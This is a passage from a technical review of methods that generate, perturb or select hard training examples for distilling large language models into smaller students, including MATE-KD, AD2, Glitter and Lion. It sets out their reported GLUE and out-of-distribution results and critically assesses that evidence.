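MATE-KD gets around this with Gumbel-Softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. It builds on a way of drawing a word at random. Suppose the generator gives word $i$ the probability $\pi_i$. Draw a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each word, compute the noise $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$, and pick the word with the largest $\ln\pi_i + g_i$. This picks word $i$ with probability exactly $\pi_i$. Gumbel-Softmax replaces "pick the largest" with a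 softmax at temperature $\tau$:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\ln\pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ln\pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

For example, suppose the generator gives "good" a probability of 0.6, "dull" 0.3 and "odd" 0.1, and the noise is 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3. Adding the noise to the log-probabilities gives about −0.41, 0.00 and −2.60, so "dull" has the highest total and is the word drawn. At $\tau=1$, the softmax gives the blend (0.38, 0.57, 0.04). At $\tau=0.2$, it gives (0.12, 0.88, 0.00), which is much closer to a definite choice. The blend changes smoothly with the generator's probabilities, so it has a usable gradient.

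A blend of words isn't text, however, so MATE-KD uses the straight-through version. In the forward pass, the teacher and student receive the single word "dull". In the backward pass, MATE-KD computes the generator's gradient as if the generator had output the blend. If the gradient indicates that more weight on "good" would have raised the disagreement, the update makes "good" more likely next time. This is only an estimate, because neither model has processed the sentence with "good" in it.

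Raising the temperature makes the gradients vary less from one draw to the next, but they match the real choice less well because the blend is further from it. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and gradually lower it. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) still describes the same estimator as having low bias but high variance at small temperatures.

Choosing actual words helps with distillation because it lets the teacher and student have embeddings of different sizes. Looking up a word's embedding is the same as multiplying an embedding table by a vector that has a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. The teacher and student can each apply their own table to the same vector, but both models and the generator must share a vocabulary.

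Rashid and colleagues also say that the method needs only the teacher's logits, so the teacher could be a large model accessed over the internet. Logits are enough to update the student, but probably not the generator. The teacher's output also depends on the altered text, so the full gradient of the disagreement between teacher and student passes through the teacher's weights, and a service that returns only logits can't supply it. The generator could be trained without the teacher's part of the gradient, but Fang and colleagues call that part indispensable early in training, when their randomly initialised student gives no useful guidance. Leaving it out may do less harm when the student is pre-trained.

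### MATE-KD's scores on GLUE

The main experiment distilled RoBERTa-large into DistilRoBERTa. On the GLUE development sets, Rashid and colleagues report:

| Training | CoLA | RTE | MNLI | QQP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, labels only | 56.6 | 65.7 | 84.1 | 90.8 | 78.78 |
| Plain distillation | 60.9 | 71.1 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 80.77 |
| Distillation with word replacement | 61.3 | 72.5 | 84.4 | 91.7 | 81.12 |
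| MATE-KD | 65.9 | 75.0 | 85.8 | 91.9 | 82.64 |
| Teacher | 68.1 | 86.3 | 90.2 | 91.5 | 85.28 |

The average covers nine tasks, including WNLI, on which every model scored 56.3. This slightly reduces the differences between the models' averages. MATE-KD closed about 41% of the gap between plain distillation and the teacher.

TinyBERT's word-replacement method picks a few words at random and substitutes words with similar embeddings, without searching for disagreement between teacher and student. It closed only 8% of the gap. Rashid and colleagues used one altered copy of each training example for both methods, because the full output of TinyBERT's code, about 20 times the original data, gave poor results. MATE-KD's advantage therefore doesn't come just from having more data. But its generator also fits each word to the surrounding sentence, which TinyBERT's method does not, so only an ablation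 can show how much the search adds.

Scores improved most over plain distillation on CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (5.0 points), and next most on RTE, a small inference task (3.9 points). These two tasks account for more than half of the total improvement. Scores on the other tasks rose by 0.3 to 1.7 points.

This partly fits the idea that generated text fills gaps in the training data. RTE has about 2,500 training pairs, while QQP, with the smallest gain, has 363,000. MNLI is larger still and gained 1.7 points, so size can't be the whole explanation. CoLA may also be a special case, because a clumsy rewrite is a perfectly relevant example when the task is to spot bad English. (Word replacement must produce clumsy sentences too, though, and it added only 0.4 points there.)

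The scores for individual tasks are less reliable than the average. RTE's development set has only 277 pairs, so its gain amounts to about 11 more correct answers, and a single score has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Rashid and colleagues also chose each student's best checkpoint using the same development sets on which they report scores. The hidden GLUE test sets are therefore a better check, and the average there rose from 78.9 to 80.9. BERT-large, which has four times as many parameters as the student, scored 80.5.

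The tasks ranked differently by gain on the test sets, where MRPC, the small paraphrase task, gained 5.7 points in F1, CoLA gained 1.7 points, and RTE gained 0.9. For this submission, the RTE student was started from one already trained on MNLI, which may have reduced how much the generator could improve it.

In a second experiment, with BERT-base as the teacher, a DistilBERT student trained with MATE-KD averaged 83.3 on eight tasks, slightly above the teacher's 82.9. A student can outperform its teacher because it also trains on the correct labels.

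Rashid and colleagues tested the masking rate on two tasks:

| Masking rate | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.4 | 74.0 |
| 20% | 85.5 | 74.8 |
| 30% | 85.8 | 75.0 |
| 40% | 84.7 | 75.4 |
| 50% | 84.6 | 74.6 |

The best rate was 30% on MNLI and 40% on RTE, but the best and worst rates on RTE differ by only about four sentence pairs, which is almost no evidence about the best setting. The drop on MNLI above 30% is more believable, because it is about as large as the full spread among the 100 BERT models that McCoy, Min and Linzen trained on MNLI, and the scores at 40% and 50% agree. The drop suggests that too much rewriting moves the text away from what the teacher learned. Even so, every rate beat plain distillation on both tasks.

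### ComKD and CILDA

ComKD (Combined-KD; Li et al., 2021) keeps the masked generator but changes how the student learns. It addresses the capacity gap, in which the same student can do worse when its teacher is much larger. In the first phase, the student matches the teacher's logits multiplied by a factor $t$ that rises from 0.1 to 1 over ten epochs. If the teacher's probabilities are (0.9, 0.1), the student's first target is about (0.55, 0.45). The student itself has to begin with low confidence because ComKD scales down only the teacher's outputs, whereas ordinary distillation softens the outputs of both models.

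In the second phase, the student trains for ten epochs on the correct labels of the original examples, without the teacher or the generator. ComKD also replaces the KL divergence with the mean squared difference between logits when training both the student and the generator.

The scaling has a side effect that Li and colleagues don't discuss. The generator compares the student with the teacher's full logits, but the student is trained to match scaled-down logits. Early on, even a student that matched its target perfectly would differ most from the teacher where the teacher was most confident. For the first few epochs, the generator is therefore probably learning to write text that makes the teacher confident more than text that the student gets wrong.

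With the RoBERTa models, ComKD averaged 83.9 on the GLUE development sets against 82.7 for MATE-KD, and 81.5 against 80.8 on the test sets. With BERT-base as teacher, ComKD's development average was only 0.2 points higher (80.7 against 80.5). Li and colleagues attribute the difference in gains to the capacity gap between teacher and student, which is wider with the larger RoBERTa teacher.

About half of the 1.2-point gain with RoBERTa comes from RTE, where the score rose from 75.0 to 80.1. ComKD trained on RTE for 210 epochs, while the RoBERTa student in MATE-KD trained for 30. The softened targets may well help, but we can't tell how much from a comparison with such unequal training.

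In *CILDA*, Haidar, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2022) add a second term to the generator's objective that compares the intermediate layers of the teacher and student. They argue that the two models can give similar final answers while representing a sentence very differently internally, and that a good hard example should expose differences in both the answers and the representations.

For each sentence, they join the vectors from all of a model's layers and project the result down to 128 numbers, giving $h_k^{\text{teacher}}$ and $h_k^{\text{student}}$ for sentence $k$. The new term is a contrastive loss:

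$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRD}} = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(h_k^{\text{teacher}}, h_k^{\text{student}})/\tau_2\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\cos(h_k^{\text{teacher}}, h_j^{\text{student}})/\tau_2\big)}$$

The sum runs over all sentences in the batch, and $\tau_2$ is another temperature. The loss is low when the teacher's vector for a sentence is closer to the student's vector for that sentence than to the student's vectors for the others. The generator is trained to raise this loss along with the KL divergence, which pushes it toward text that the student's inner layers confuse with other text. The drawback is that CILDA needs access to the teacher's inner layers as well as its logits.

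CILDA averaged 86.5 on eight development sets, excluding WNLI, and MATE-KD averaged 86.2. CILDA's true lead is probably larger, because the QNLI score used for MATE-KD seems to be wrong. Haidar and colleagues and Li and colleagues both give it as 94.6, but it was 92.5 in the original MATE-KD results. The teacher scored 94.6 on QNLI, so someone probably copied the wrong number. With 92.5, MATE-KD's average falls to 85.9 and CILDA's lead doubles to 0.6 points. CILDA also led by 0.6 points on the test sets, scoring 84.5 to MATE-KD's 83.9.

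It isn't clear that harder text produced this gain. For the student's training on altered text, Haidar and colleagues list a third loss weight, 1/9, which apparently applies to the contrastive term. If so, the student also learned directly from the teacher's inner layers, which can help even without a generator. They don't compare CILDA with ComKD, whose development scores on the same eight tasks average about 87.2.

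Both successors therefore improve on MATE-KD by about a point or less on average, while MATE-KD improves on plain distillation by roughly two points. Their reported out-of-distribution scores are also better than MATE-KD's on some tests.

### How the generator goes wrong

A generator trained only to make the teacher and student disagree can produce nonsense. MATE-KD doesn't have the penalty that kept the zero-shot generator close to real sentences, and instead relies on the unmasked words to keep the text sensible. The results are sometimes odd. In one film review, the generator changed "a perfectly pleasant if slightly pokey comedy" to "a 10 pleasant if slightly pokey comedy".

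Implausible examples can still help a student learn. Fang and colleagues trained an excellent student on unrecognisable images, and varied nonsense text raised MNLI accuracy in the zero-shot experiments. Fluent text is not always useful. When Rashid and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia sentences in those experiments with text from the language model GPT-2, the student scored 60.0% on MNLI, compared with 60.2% for Wikipedia. Both kinds of text were fluent but largely unrelated to the task.

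Repetition did far more damage. Fang and colleagues argue that a generator can't keep producing one kind of input for long, because the student soon learns it, its disagreement with the teacher falls, and the generator has to try something else. This seems to have held for their images, which remained varied. It did not hold for text in the zero-shot experiments, where the generator without safeguards kept repeating frequent tokens. The gradient estimated through a choice of words may be too crude to move the generator away from those tokens.

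Drift away from the task is harder to notice, because the overall score can rise while one class gets worse. In the zero-shot experiments, adding generated pairs raised the F1 score from 67.2 to 73.2 for "neutral" pairs and from 51.6 to 57.8 for "entailment", but lowered it from 68.6 to 65.3 for "contradiction". The two sentences in a generated pair rarely shared any words. Rashid and colleagues say this made the student less dependent on word overlap, which was a weakness of the Wikipedia pairs. But two strings of unrelated words seldom contradict each other, so the extra data probably taught the student little about contradiction.

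MATE-KD could drift in a similar way on sentence pairs. At a 30% masking rate, the generator replaces about nine tokens in a 30-token pair, and the original relation between the sentences may no longer hold. The teacher still assigns one of the three labels, and the student learns to copy it.

The KL divergence on generated text is a poor warning sign because it can be high for both useful examples and gibberish. Comparing the student's accuracy in each class on ordinary validation data with that of a student trained by plain distillation is more informative, and so is reading a sample of the generated text. Rashid and colleagues suggest that later versions of MATE-KD could filter the generated sentences using the original labels and a measure of semantic quality.

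## Perturbing embeddings and selecting from a pool

Two ways of obtaining hard examples take less compute than training a generator. One keeps the words of a training example and slightly shifts the student's embeddings of them. The other prepares a pool of candidate sentences and trains the student only on those it currently handles worst.

### AD2

Embeddings are continuous, so a gradient can show directly which shift would push the student away from its teacher. Zhang, Naresh and He (2022), in *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation of Pre-trained Transformers*, use this in a method called AD2. For each training example $x$, it works as follows:

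1. The teacher reads the original text and produces a soft label.
2. The student converts the text into embeddings $g(x)$. Each one is the sum of a vector for the token, one for its position and one for the sentence it belongs to.
3. One gradient step finds a small shift $\delta$ that moves the student's output away from the soft label.
4. The student trains on both $g(x)$ and $g(x)+\delta$. The target is the same soft label both times.

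Step 3 approximates

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(p^{\text{student}}(g(x)+\delta),\; p^{\text{teacher}}(x)\big)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. The student's loss then has three terms of equal weight: cross-entropy with the correct label, KL divergence from the teacher on the original input, and KL divergence from the same soft label on the shifted input.

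The radius $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-5}$ and the step size is $10^{-3}$. Unless the gradient is very small, a step overshoots the radius and AD2 shortens the shift back to $\varepsilon$. The gradient therefore mostly determines the direction of the shift, and $\varepsilon$ determines its length.

Zhang, Naresh and He distilled BERT-base into a six-layer student with 66 million parameters. On the GLUE development sets, plain distillation averaged 82.3, AD2 83.6 and the teacher 83.9, based on the median of five runs per task. AD2 therefore closed about 80% of the gap between the plainly distilled student and the teacher, but that gap was only 1.6 points. The teacher was also weak on RTE, scoring 64.2 compared with 66.0 for the plainly distilled student.

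Training on MNLI with AD2 took 5.9 hours on one GPU, compared with 85 hours for TinyBERT's word replacement. TinyBERT is slow because it searches a large table of word vectors for replacements and makes the training set at least ten times larger. But Rashid and colleagues got better results from a single altered copy of the data than from TinyBERT's full output, so many of those 85 hours may be unnecessary. Plain distillation is a fairer comparison. It needs one forward and backward pass through the student per example, while AD2 needs three, one to find the shift and two to train, so AD2 should take up to three times as long.

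AD2 also averaged higher than TinyBERT's method on seven tasks (81.7 against 81.0), but only because of CoLA, where it scored 54.7 against 49.5. The averages on the other six tasks are practically equal, and TinyBERT's method did much better on RTE (72.9 against 68.2).

### What the shift contributes

The comparison with plain distillation changes two things at once, because the full version of AD2 also trains the student to copy the teacher's intermediate layers. Zhang, Naresh and He removed the components one at a time on six tasks. They left plain distillation out of this experiment, but its average on the same tasks can be worked out from their main results:

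| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.3 |
| Labels only, with shifted inputs | 85.2 |
| Plain distillation | 85.1 |
| Distillation with shifted inputs | 85.9 |
| Full AD2, with intermediate layers | 86.2 |

Training on shifted inputs accounts for about 0.8 points of AD2's lead over plain distillation, and copying the layers accounts for 0.3. The shifted inputs help about as much without a teacher (0.9 points) as with one, so their benefit doesn't seem to depend on distillation.

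The gain may not depend on the adversarial search either. BERT's word vectors have lengths of roughly 1, so a shift of $10^{-5}$ leaves them almost unchanged. For that shift to change the student's loss by 0.01, the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings would need a length of 1,000. If the code really used the published radius, the student was practically training on the same input twice. The gain could then come from the extra weight on the soft labels, or from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so makes two passes over the same input differ slightly.

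Zhang, Naresh and He didn't run the obvious control, a random shift of the same length. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison for ordinary fine-tuning in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*. They started from SMART, a method that searches for the shift that most changes a model's output and penalises the change. They kept the penalty but replaced the search with random noise, and RoBERTa-large did just as well on most of the tasks they report. The best of ten runs scored 91.1% on MNLI, the same as SMART, and 71.2 on CoLA against SMART's 70.6. By their count, standard fine-tuning takes three forward passes per example, random noise takes four and SMART takes at least six.

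That experiment had no teacher, so it doesn't test AD2 directly. But AD2's shifts also help without a teacher, and in that setting the case for a search looks weak.

The stronger claim that AD2 lets a student learn more from a better teacher also has little support. With BERT-large as the teacher, AD2 beat plain distillation by 1.2 points, but the AD2 student averaged 85.7, slightly below the 85.9 that AD2 reached on the same scores with BERT-base as the teacher. Zhang, Naresh and He report no OOD or attack tests, so AD2's effect on robustness is unknown.

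### FreeLB and mismatched embeddings

An earlier attempt that failed helps explain AD2's design. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) developed FreeLB for ordinary fine-tuning. It also trains a model on adversarially shifted embeddings, and it raised BERT-base's GLUE test score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8.

Rashid and colleagues tested FreeLB on DistilRoBERTa to compare it with MATE-KD. Without a teacher, FreeLB raised the student's average score from 78.78 to 80.01. With distillation, it reached 80.06, while distillation alone reached 80.77. About nine-tenths of the gap between those last two scores comes from CoLA and RTE, which have small datasets, so it's safer to say that FreeLB added nothing to distillation than that it did harm.

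They attribute this to FreeLB choosing the shift from the student's output without using the teacher's. Running the teacher on the shifted input isn't straightforward, because the two models have different embeddings. DistilRoBERTa's vectors contain 768 numbers and RoBERTa-large's contain 1,024, so a shift in one has no exact counterpart in the other. Even if the sizes matched, the student's embeddings would have to stay frozen at the teacher's values, which usually lowers accuracy.

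AD2 avoids this by never showing the teacher the shifted input. It uses the soft label for the original text both to guide the search and as the target. That is reasonable for a tiny shift, which shouldn't change the correct answer, but the student receives no teacher outputs beyond those it would get from plain distillation. It is therefore hard to see how AD2 could expose more of the teacher's knowledge, as Zhang, Naresh and He suggest. At most, it discourages the student from changing its answer close to a training example. It doesn't reveal the teacher's behaviour in places the training data doesn't cover, which was the argument for using hard examples.

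Both models can receive the same perturbation if each applies its own embedding table to a shared vector of weights over the vocabulary. MATE-KD does this, as does *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2026). MATE-KD puts all the weight on one token, whereas Cai and colleagues keep the original token and add small random weights on eight randomly drawn tokens.

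They used this noise during the first half of pre-training a generative student with 135 million parameters and a teacher with 1.7 billion. Averaged over three runs, perturbing both models' inputs lowered the student's loss on ordinary text by 0.015 compared with standard distillation. Perturbing only the teacher's input gave about 90% of that gain. Perturbing only the student's input, as AD2 does, gave about a third of it.

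This result doesn't transfer directly to AD2, because the noise was random and far larger than AD2's shift, and the measure was loss on ordinary text. It still suggests that AD2 leaves out the more useful half of the perturbation. The embedding mismatch may also matter less than it seemed, because independent noise for each model worked as well as shared noise.

Replacing whole tokens gave the opposite pattern. With 15% of the tokens swapped for random ones, perturbing only the student's input lowered the loss by 0.013, while perturbing the teacher's input as well lowered it by only 0.003. Cai and colleagues explain that replacement removes the original token, so the teacher is predicting from different text. They ran this comparison only once, and the gain from their noise varied by up to 0.008 between runs. Still, results for embedding noise may not hold for edited sentences.

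### Selecting among retrieved sentences

Selection avoids both the embedding problem and the need to train a generator. Kamalloo, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not Far Away, Not So Close*, apply it to sentences that already exist. Their method, MiniMax-kNN, works as follows:

1. An encoder that places paraphrases close together searches 100 million web sentences for the nearest neighbours of each training example.
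2. The teacher re-ranks these neighbours by how close they are to the original in its own last layer. The procedure usually keeps eight, and on two of the five tasks it also discards any beyond a set distance.
3. During training, the teacher and the current student both read the neighbours, and the procedure computes the KL divergence for each one.
4. The student trains on the original example and on the neighbours with the highest divergence. The teacher's soft labels are the targets for the neighbours.

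The scores come from the current student, so they stay up to date, whereas a generator's targets can become outdated. The search only selects from the examples it retrieved, so it can't produce harder ones, but it also can't drift toward gibberish.

Kamalloo and colleagues distilled RoBERTa-large into DistilRoBERTa on five classification tasks. Distillation alone averaged 84.6% on the test sets. Adding all eight retrieved neighbours gave 85.3%, and adding only the hardest gave 85.7%. They kept four of the eight neighbours on three tasks, two on product reviews and one on insult detection. On product reviews, neither method of adding neighbours beat distillation alone.

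The 0.4-point advantage over using all eight is doubtful, because it depends on choosing a favourable number of neighbours for each task. Kamalloo and colleagues also report results for keeping one, two, four or six neighbours on every task. Averaged over those four settings, selection scores 85.3%, the same as no selection. It does, however, achieve similar accuracy with fewer examples.

The time savings from selection are also limited, because both models must process every candidate before the procedure can discard any. The implementation added to the time by running the selected sentences through the student again. Selection cut the time per epoch by 61% for insults and 30% for product reviews. It made almost no difference on SST-5, a sentiment task with five grades, and it made training about 30% slower on SST-2 and on TREC, which sorts questions by type.

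An ablation on SST-5 separates the parts of the method:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 53.2 |
| With eight random web sentences | 54.4 |
| With eight nearest neighbours | 54.7 |
| With neighbours re-ranked by the teacher | 55.2 |
| The same, with a distance limit | 55.0 |
| With only the hardest neighbours, same limit | 55.4 |

Random sentences account for more than half of the improvement, though most presumably have nothing to do with films. Choosing the hardest neighbours adds 0.4 points, or about nine reviews out of 2,200. Experiments with only 20 training examples per class, and RoBERTa-large as both teacher and student, provide somewhat better evidence that selection helps. Over 20 runs per task, selection beat using all ten neighbours on all five tasks, by about 0.6 points on average.

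The retrieved text ranges from good paraphrases to unrelated sentences. One neighbour of "this is a stunning film, a one-of-a-kind tour de force" is a good paraphrase, "Here is masterful film-making in action". But the nearest neighbour of the very negative "final verdict: you've seen it all before" is "Below is the final result", and a question about why the body shivers in the cold retrieved three questions about the minimum wage. The teacher put all three in the same category as the original question, so checking labels alone would not have caught the mistake.

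Kamalloo and colleagues didn't test MiniMax-kNN on OOD data.

### Glitter

The same lead researchers then replaced web search with a pool that any rewriting method can fill. Glitter, from Kamalloo, Rezagholizadeh and Ghodsi (2022), in *When Chosen Wisely, More Data Is What You Need*, typically starts with eight rewrites of each training example, all made before training. At each step it ranks the eight by teacher-student KL divergence and keeps the worst one or two. The student trains on those and the original:

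$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, p^{\text{student}}(x)\big) + \frac{1-\alpha}{k+1}\sum_{x'\in\{x\}\cup X^*} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{teacher}}(x')\,\|\,p^{\text{student}}(x')\big)$$

$X^*$ is the set of $k$ selected rewrites, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 on most tasks. Glitter trains the student on only one or two of every eight rewrites. Kamalloo and colleagues report that training was 50% faster with one rewrite than with all eight, and 30% faster with two.

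They filled the pool in three ways: replacing and deleting words at random, translating into German and back, or masking 15% of the tokens and letting BERT-large fill the gaps. With RoBERTa-large as teacher and DistilRoBERTa as student, plain distillation averaged 81.7 on eight GLUE test sets. The results with each pool were:

| Pool | All eight rewrites | Hardest one or two |
|---|---|---|
| Random word edits | 81.8 | 81.8 |
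| Back-translation | 82.1 | 82.3 |
| Masked tokens | 82.6 | 83.0 |

The choice of rewriting method mattered more than the selection. MATE-KD's published results average 82.8 on the same tasks, so selecting from a pool generated by an ordinary pre-trained BERT did at least as well as training an adversarial generator.

Part of Glitter's advantage over using all eight rewrites may come from the weight given to the original text rather than from difficulty. In the loss above, the original receives a third of the distillation weight when $k=2$ but only a ninth when $k=8$. Selecting rewrites at random would control for this, but Kamalloo and colleagues tried it only in self-distillation, where teacher and student are the same size. The hardest rewrites beat random ones by about 1.4 or 1.5 points on SST-2, MRPC and RTE and by 0.2 on QNLI. This favours hard examples, but some of these differences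 are probably noise, since shrinking the pool from eight rewrites to six lowered the SST-2 score by 1.1 points and shrinking it further to four raised the score by 0.3. The comparison also used only the ordinary development sets.

### Glitter on out-of-distribution tests

For distilled students, Kamalloo and colleagues report nine OOD tests. These are the results with the masked-token pool:

| Test (training data) | Labels only | Plain distillation | All eight | Hardest |
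|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (SST-2) | 90.2 | 90.6 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| IMDB contrast set (SST-2) | 87.6 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| IMDB counterfactuals (SST-2) | 92.5 | 93.2 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| SICK (STS-B) | 79.6 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Medical questions (QQP) | 67.3 | 65.6 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| PAWS (QQP) | 36.3 | 33.1 | 33.7 | 35.3 |
| SciTail (MNLI) | 74.8 | 77.3 | 77.4 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial NLI (MNLI) | 27.8 | 28.9 | 28.5 | 29.9 |
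| HANS (RTE) | 71.3 | 70.6 | 69.3 | 70.9 |

The contrast set and the counterfactuals contain reviews that people edited to change their sentiment. The SICK task is to rate how similar two captions are in meaning, and SciTail is an inference task built from school science questions.

Glitter beats plain distillation on eight of the nine tests, by 1.1 points on average over all nine. Most of the gains are small, and two are weak evidence because they are on PAWS and Adversarial NLI, where every student scores below the majority-class baseline. The largest gain is 3.2 points, on medical questions, but plain distillation did worse there than training on labels alone, and Glitter's gain over the label-only student is 1.5 points.

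On HANS, the student trained without a teacher or extra data did best. (These students were trained on RTE, so their HANS scores aren't comparable with those of MNLI-trained students.) Kamalloo and colleagues conclude that augmentation doesn't help on HANS. It can hurt performance substantially if the rewrites are poor. With random word edits in the pool, Glitter scored 65.6% on HANS, five points below plain distillation, and its average over the nine tests was also slightly lower.

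The results for question answering are more consistent. The student trained on SQuAD, where a model finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, and the pool contained back-translated questions. The tests covered four kinds of text:

| Training | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 81.1 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 65.7 | 63.0 |
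| All eight | 81.8 | 77.3 | 79.0 | 65.9 | 63.3 |
| Hardest two | 83.6 | 79.3 | 80.7 | 68.1 | 64.7 |

Selection accounts for most of the improvement here, since using all eight rewrites helps very little. The average gain over plain distillation is 2.2 points on the four tests and 2.5 points on SQuAD itself. Hard examples made this student better at question answering generally, but its accuracy still falls as much as before when the text changes.

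The only out-of-distribution results with ten runs per method come from self-distillation of RoBERTa-base, trained on MNLI or SST-2. On HANS, Glitter averaged 74.6%, compared with 73.9% when using all the rewrites and 73.5% when using none. On SciTail, Glitter averaged 79.4%, slightly below the 79.9% without rewrites. The HANS gain is larger than variation between runs would explain, but the student was as big as its teacher, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of the lost capacity that makes small students fragile.

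### Cost, access and readability

Generating, shifting and selecting differ in what they demand of the teacher as well as in cost:

| Method | Main extra cost | Access to the teacher | Can a person read the examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE-KD | Training a generator; the teacher must read new text throughout | Logits for the student, probably gradients for the generator | Yes, though some are nonsense |
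| AD2 | Two more training passes through the student | Output probabilities; intermediate layers for the full version | No |
| MiniMax-kNN | Searching a sentence bank; scoring every neighbour | Logits, plus the last layer for re-ranking | Yes, and people wrote many of them |
| Glitter | Making the pool; scoring every rewrite | Logits only | Yes, before training begins |

AD2 probably needs the least computation, with the student using about three times as much as in plain distillation. Glitter needs more than its reported savings suggest, because those are relative to training on all eight rewrites. If a training pass takes as much computation as three forward passes, scoring eight rewrites and training on three texts takes the equivalent of 17 forward passes, compared with 3 for plain distillation. Kamalloo and colleagues say that MATE-KD is much slower than Glitter but give no timings for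 it.

A fixed pool also reduces calls to the teacher, which helps when the teacher is large or sits behind a paid service. The teacher can label every rewrite once, and the student can reuse the stored answers in every epoch, as Kamalloo and colleagues did. AD2's output-only version needs even fewer answers, one for each original example. MATE-KD can't store the teacher's answers in advance because its generator keeps producing new sentences.

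Readable examples are most useful when something goes wrong. Someone looking through a pool can notice the questions about the minimum wage and remove them before training. With AD2, they can inspect only the original sentences.

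## Using a large language model to write hard prompts

MATE-KD and Glitter both measure difficulty by the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's output probabilities, so they need the teacher's logits. The companies that run the largest models often return only text. Text is also harder to compare. Two good explanations of photosynthesis may not share a sentence, so a difference in wording doesn't show that the student has failed. And without the teacher's weights, researchers can't compute an exact gradient for training a generator to write prompts that widen the gap between teacher and student.

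*Lion* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues, 2023) replaced both the KL divergence and the gradient with requests in plain English. The researchers asked their teacher, OpenAI's ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), to judge the student's replies and write new prompts. Researchers who copy image classifiers can estimate the missing gradient from the teacher's outputs, but Jiang and colleagues point out that those estimates rely on continuous probabilities, which a written reply doesn't provide.

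### The loop in Lion

Lion starts with 52,000 instructions from Alpaca, an earlier project that used a language model to expand 175 handwritten ones. These fill two pools, one for training the student and one, called the cache, for finding its weaknesses. The student is LLaMA, an open model from Meta, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Each round works as follows:

1. The teacher answers every instruction in the training pool, and the student trains to reproduce the answers word for word.
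2. Teacher and student both answer every instruction in the cache. ChatGPT, now acting as referee, gives each answer a score out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail.
3. An instruction counts as hard if the teacher's score is at least 1.0 higher than the student's. Otherwise it counts as easy.
4. ChatGPT, now acting as generator, receives randomly chosen hard instructions and writes a new one for each, in the same domain and of the same type. It also writes an equal number from easy instructions, in the same domain but on rarer subjects, so that the data stays varied and the student doesn't forget what it already knows.
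5. The new instructions replace the training pool and join the cache.

Three rounds add 6,000 instructions each, for a total of 70,000. Training one student took about 450,000 requests to ChatGPT and cost nearly $900.

In an invented example, the cache contains the question "A shop cuts the price of a £40 coat by 25%, then by another 10%. What does it cost now?" The teacher answers £27. The student adds the two discounts and answers £26. The referee gives the teacher 9 and the student 5 when it reads the teacher's answer first, and 8 and 6 when it reads the student's first. The averages are 8.5 and 5.5, so the gap is 3.0 and the question counts as hard.

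The generator then writes "A town of 8,000 people grows by 10% one year and shrinks by 10% the next. How many people live there now?" This question passes Lion's filter, which discards new instructions that share too long a sequence of words with an existing one. The teacher answers 7,920, and the student trains on that answer in the next round. The referee then scores both questions again. If the student has learned to apply percentages one after the other, the gap on the coat question may fall below 1.0, which would make it an easy question.

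Jiang and colleagues describe this loop as a min-max game, but no step in it maximises the gap. ChatGPT's weights never change, so the generator doesn't learn which instructions this student handles badly. They prompt it to write an instruction of similar difficulty, not a harder one, and the student trains on the result before the referee has checked whether it is hard.

### Lion's scores

The main comparison is with Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Vicuna-Instructions is a set of 80 open questions. GPT-4 grades the replies, and the score is a percentage of ChatGPT's total. AGIEval contains multiple-choice questions from exams such as the SAT, and BIG-Bench Hard contains reasoning puzzles. The scores for random guessing follow from the number of options in each task:

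| Model | Vicuna-Instructions | AGIEval | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 22.5 | 29.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 88.9 | 22.6 | 21.9 |
| Lion-7B | 93.8 | 26.3 | 32.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.6 | 29.3 | 23.3 |
| Lion-13B | 98.4 | 34.2 | 36.2 |
| ChatGPT | 100 | 47.2 | 48.9 |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that Lion-13B beats Vicuna-13B by 55% on BIG-Bench Hard, but much of that lead may come from Lion putting the answer letter first. The marking takes the first capital letter of a reply as the answer, so "The answer is B" counts as T. This probably explains why Vicuna scores well below random guessing on the benchmark. On one puzzle with seven options, it got 1.2% right, when guessing would get 14%. Lion-13B is only 6.5 points above chance, and Lion-7B is 2.3 points above.

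The comparison also can't show that hard examples helped, because Lion and Vicuna trained on entirely different data. The ablations are more useful. Jiang and colleagues varied the mix of new instructions for Lion-7B:

| New instructions, hard to easy | Vicuna-Instructions | AGIEval | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hard | 89.6 | 24.3 | 30.8 |
| 2 to 1 | 93.0 | 25.7 | 33.1 |
| 1 to 1 | 93.8 | 26.3 | 32.0 |
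| 1 to 2 | 91.8 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| All easy | 90.0 | 22.1 | 24.3 |

On both reasoning tests, all-hard data beat all-easy data and a mixture beat both, but all-hard data had no advantage on the open questions. The differences on reasoning are larger than the error from the limited number of questions (about 0.9 points for one AGIEval score), but each setting has only one score, so variation between training runs is unknown. The all-easy student also scored below chance on BIG-Bench Hard, so answer format may account for some of the gap there.

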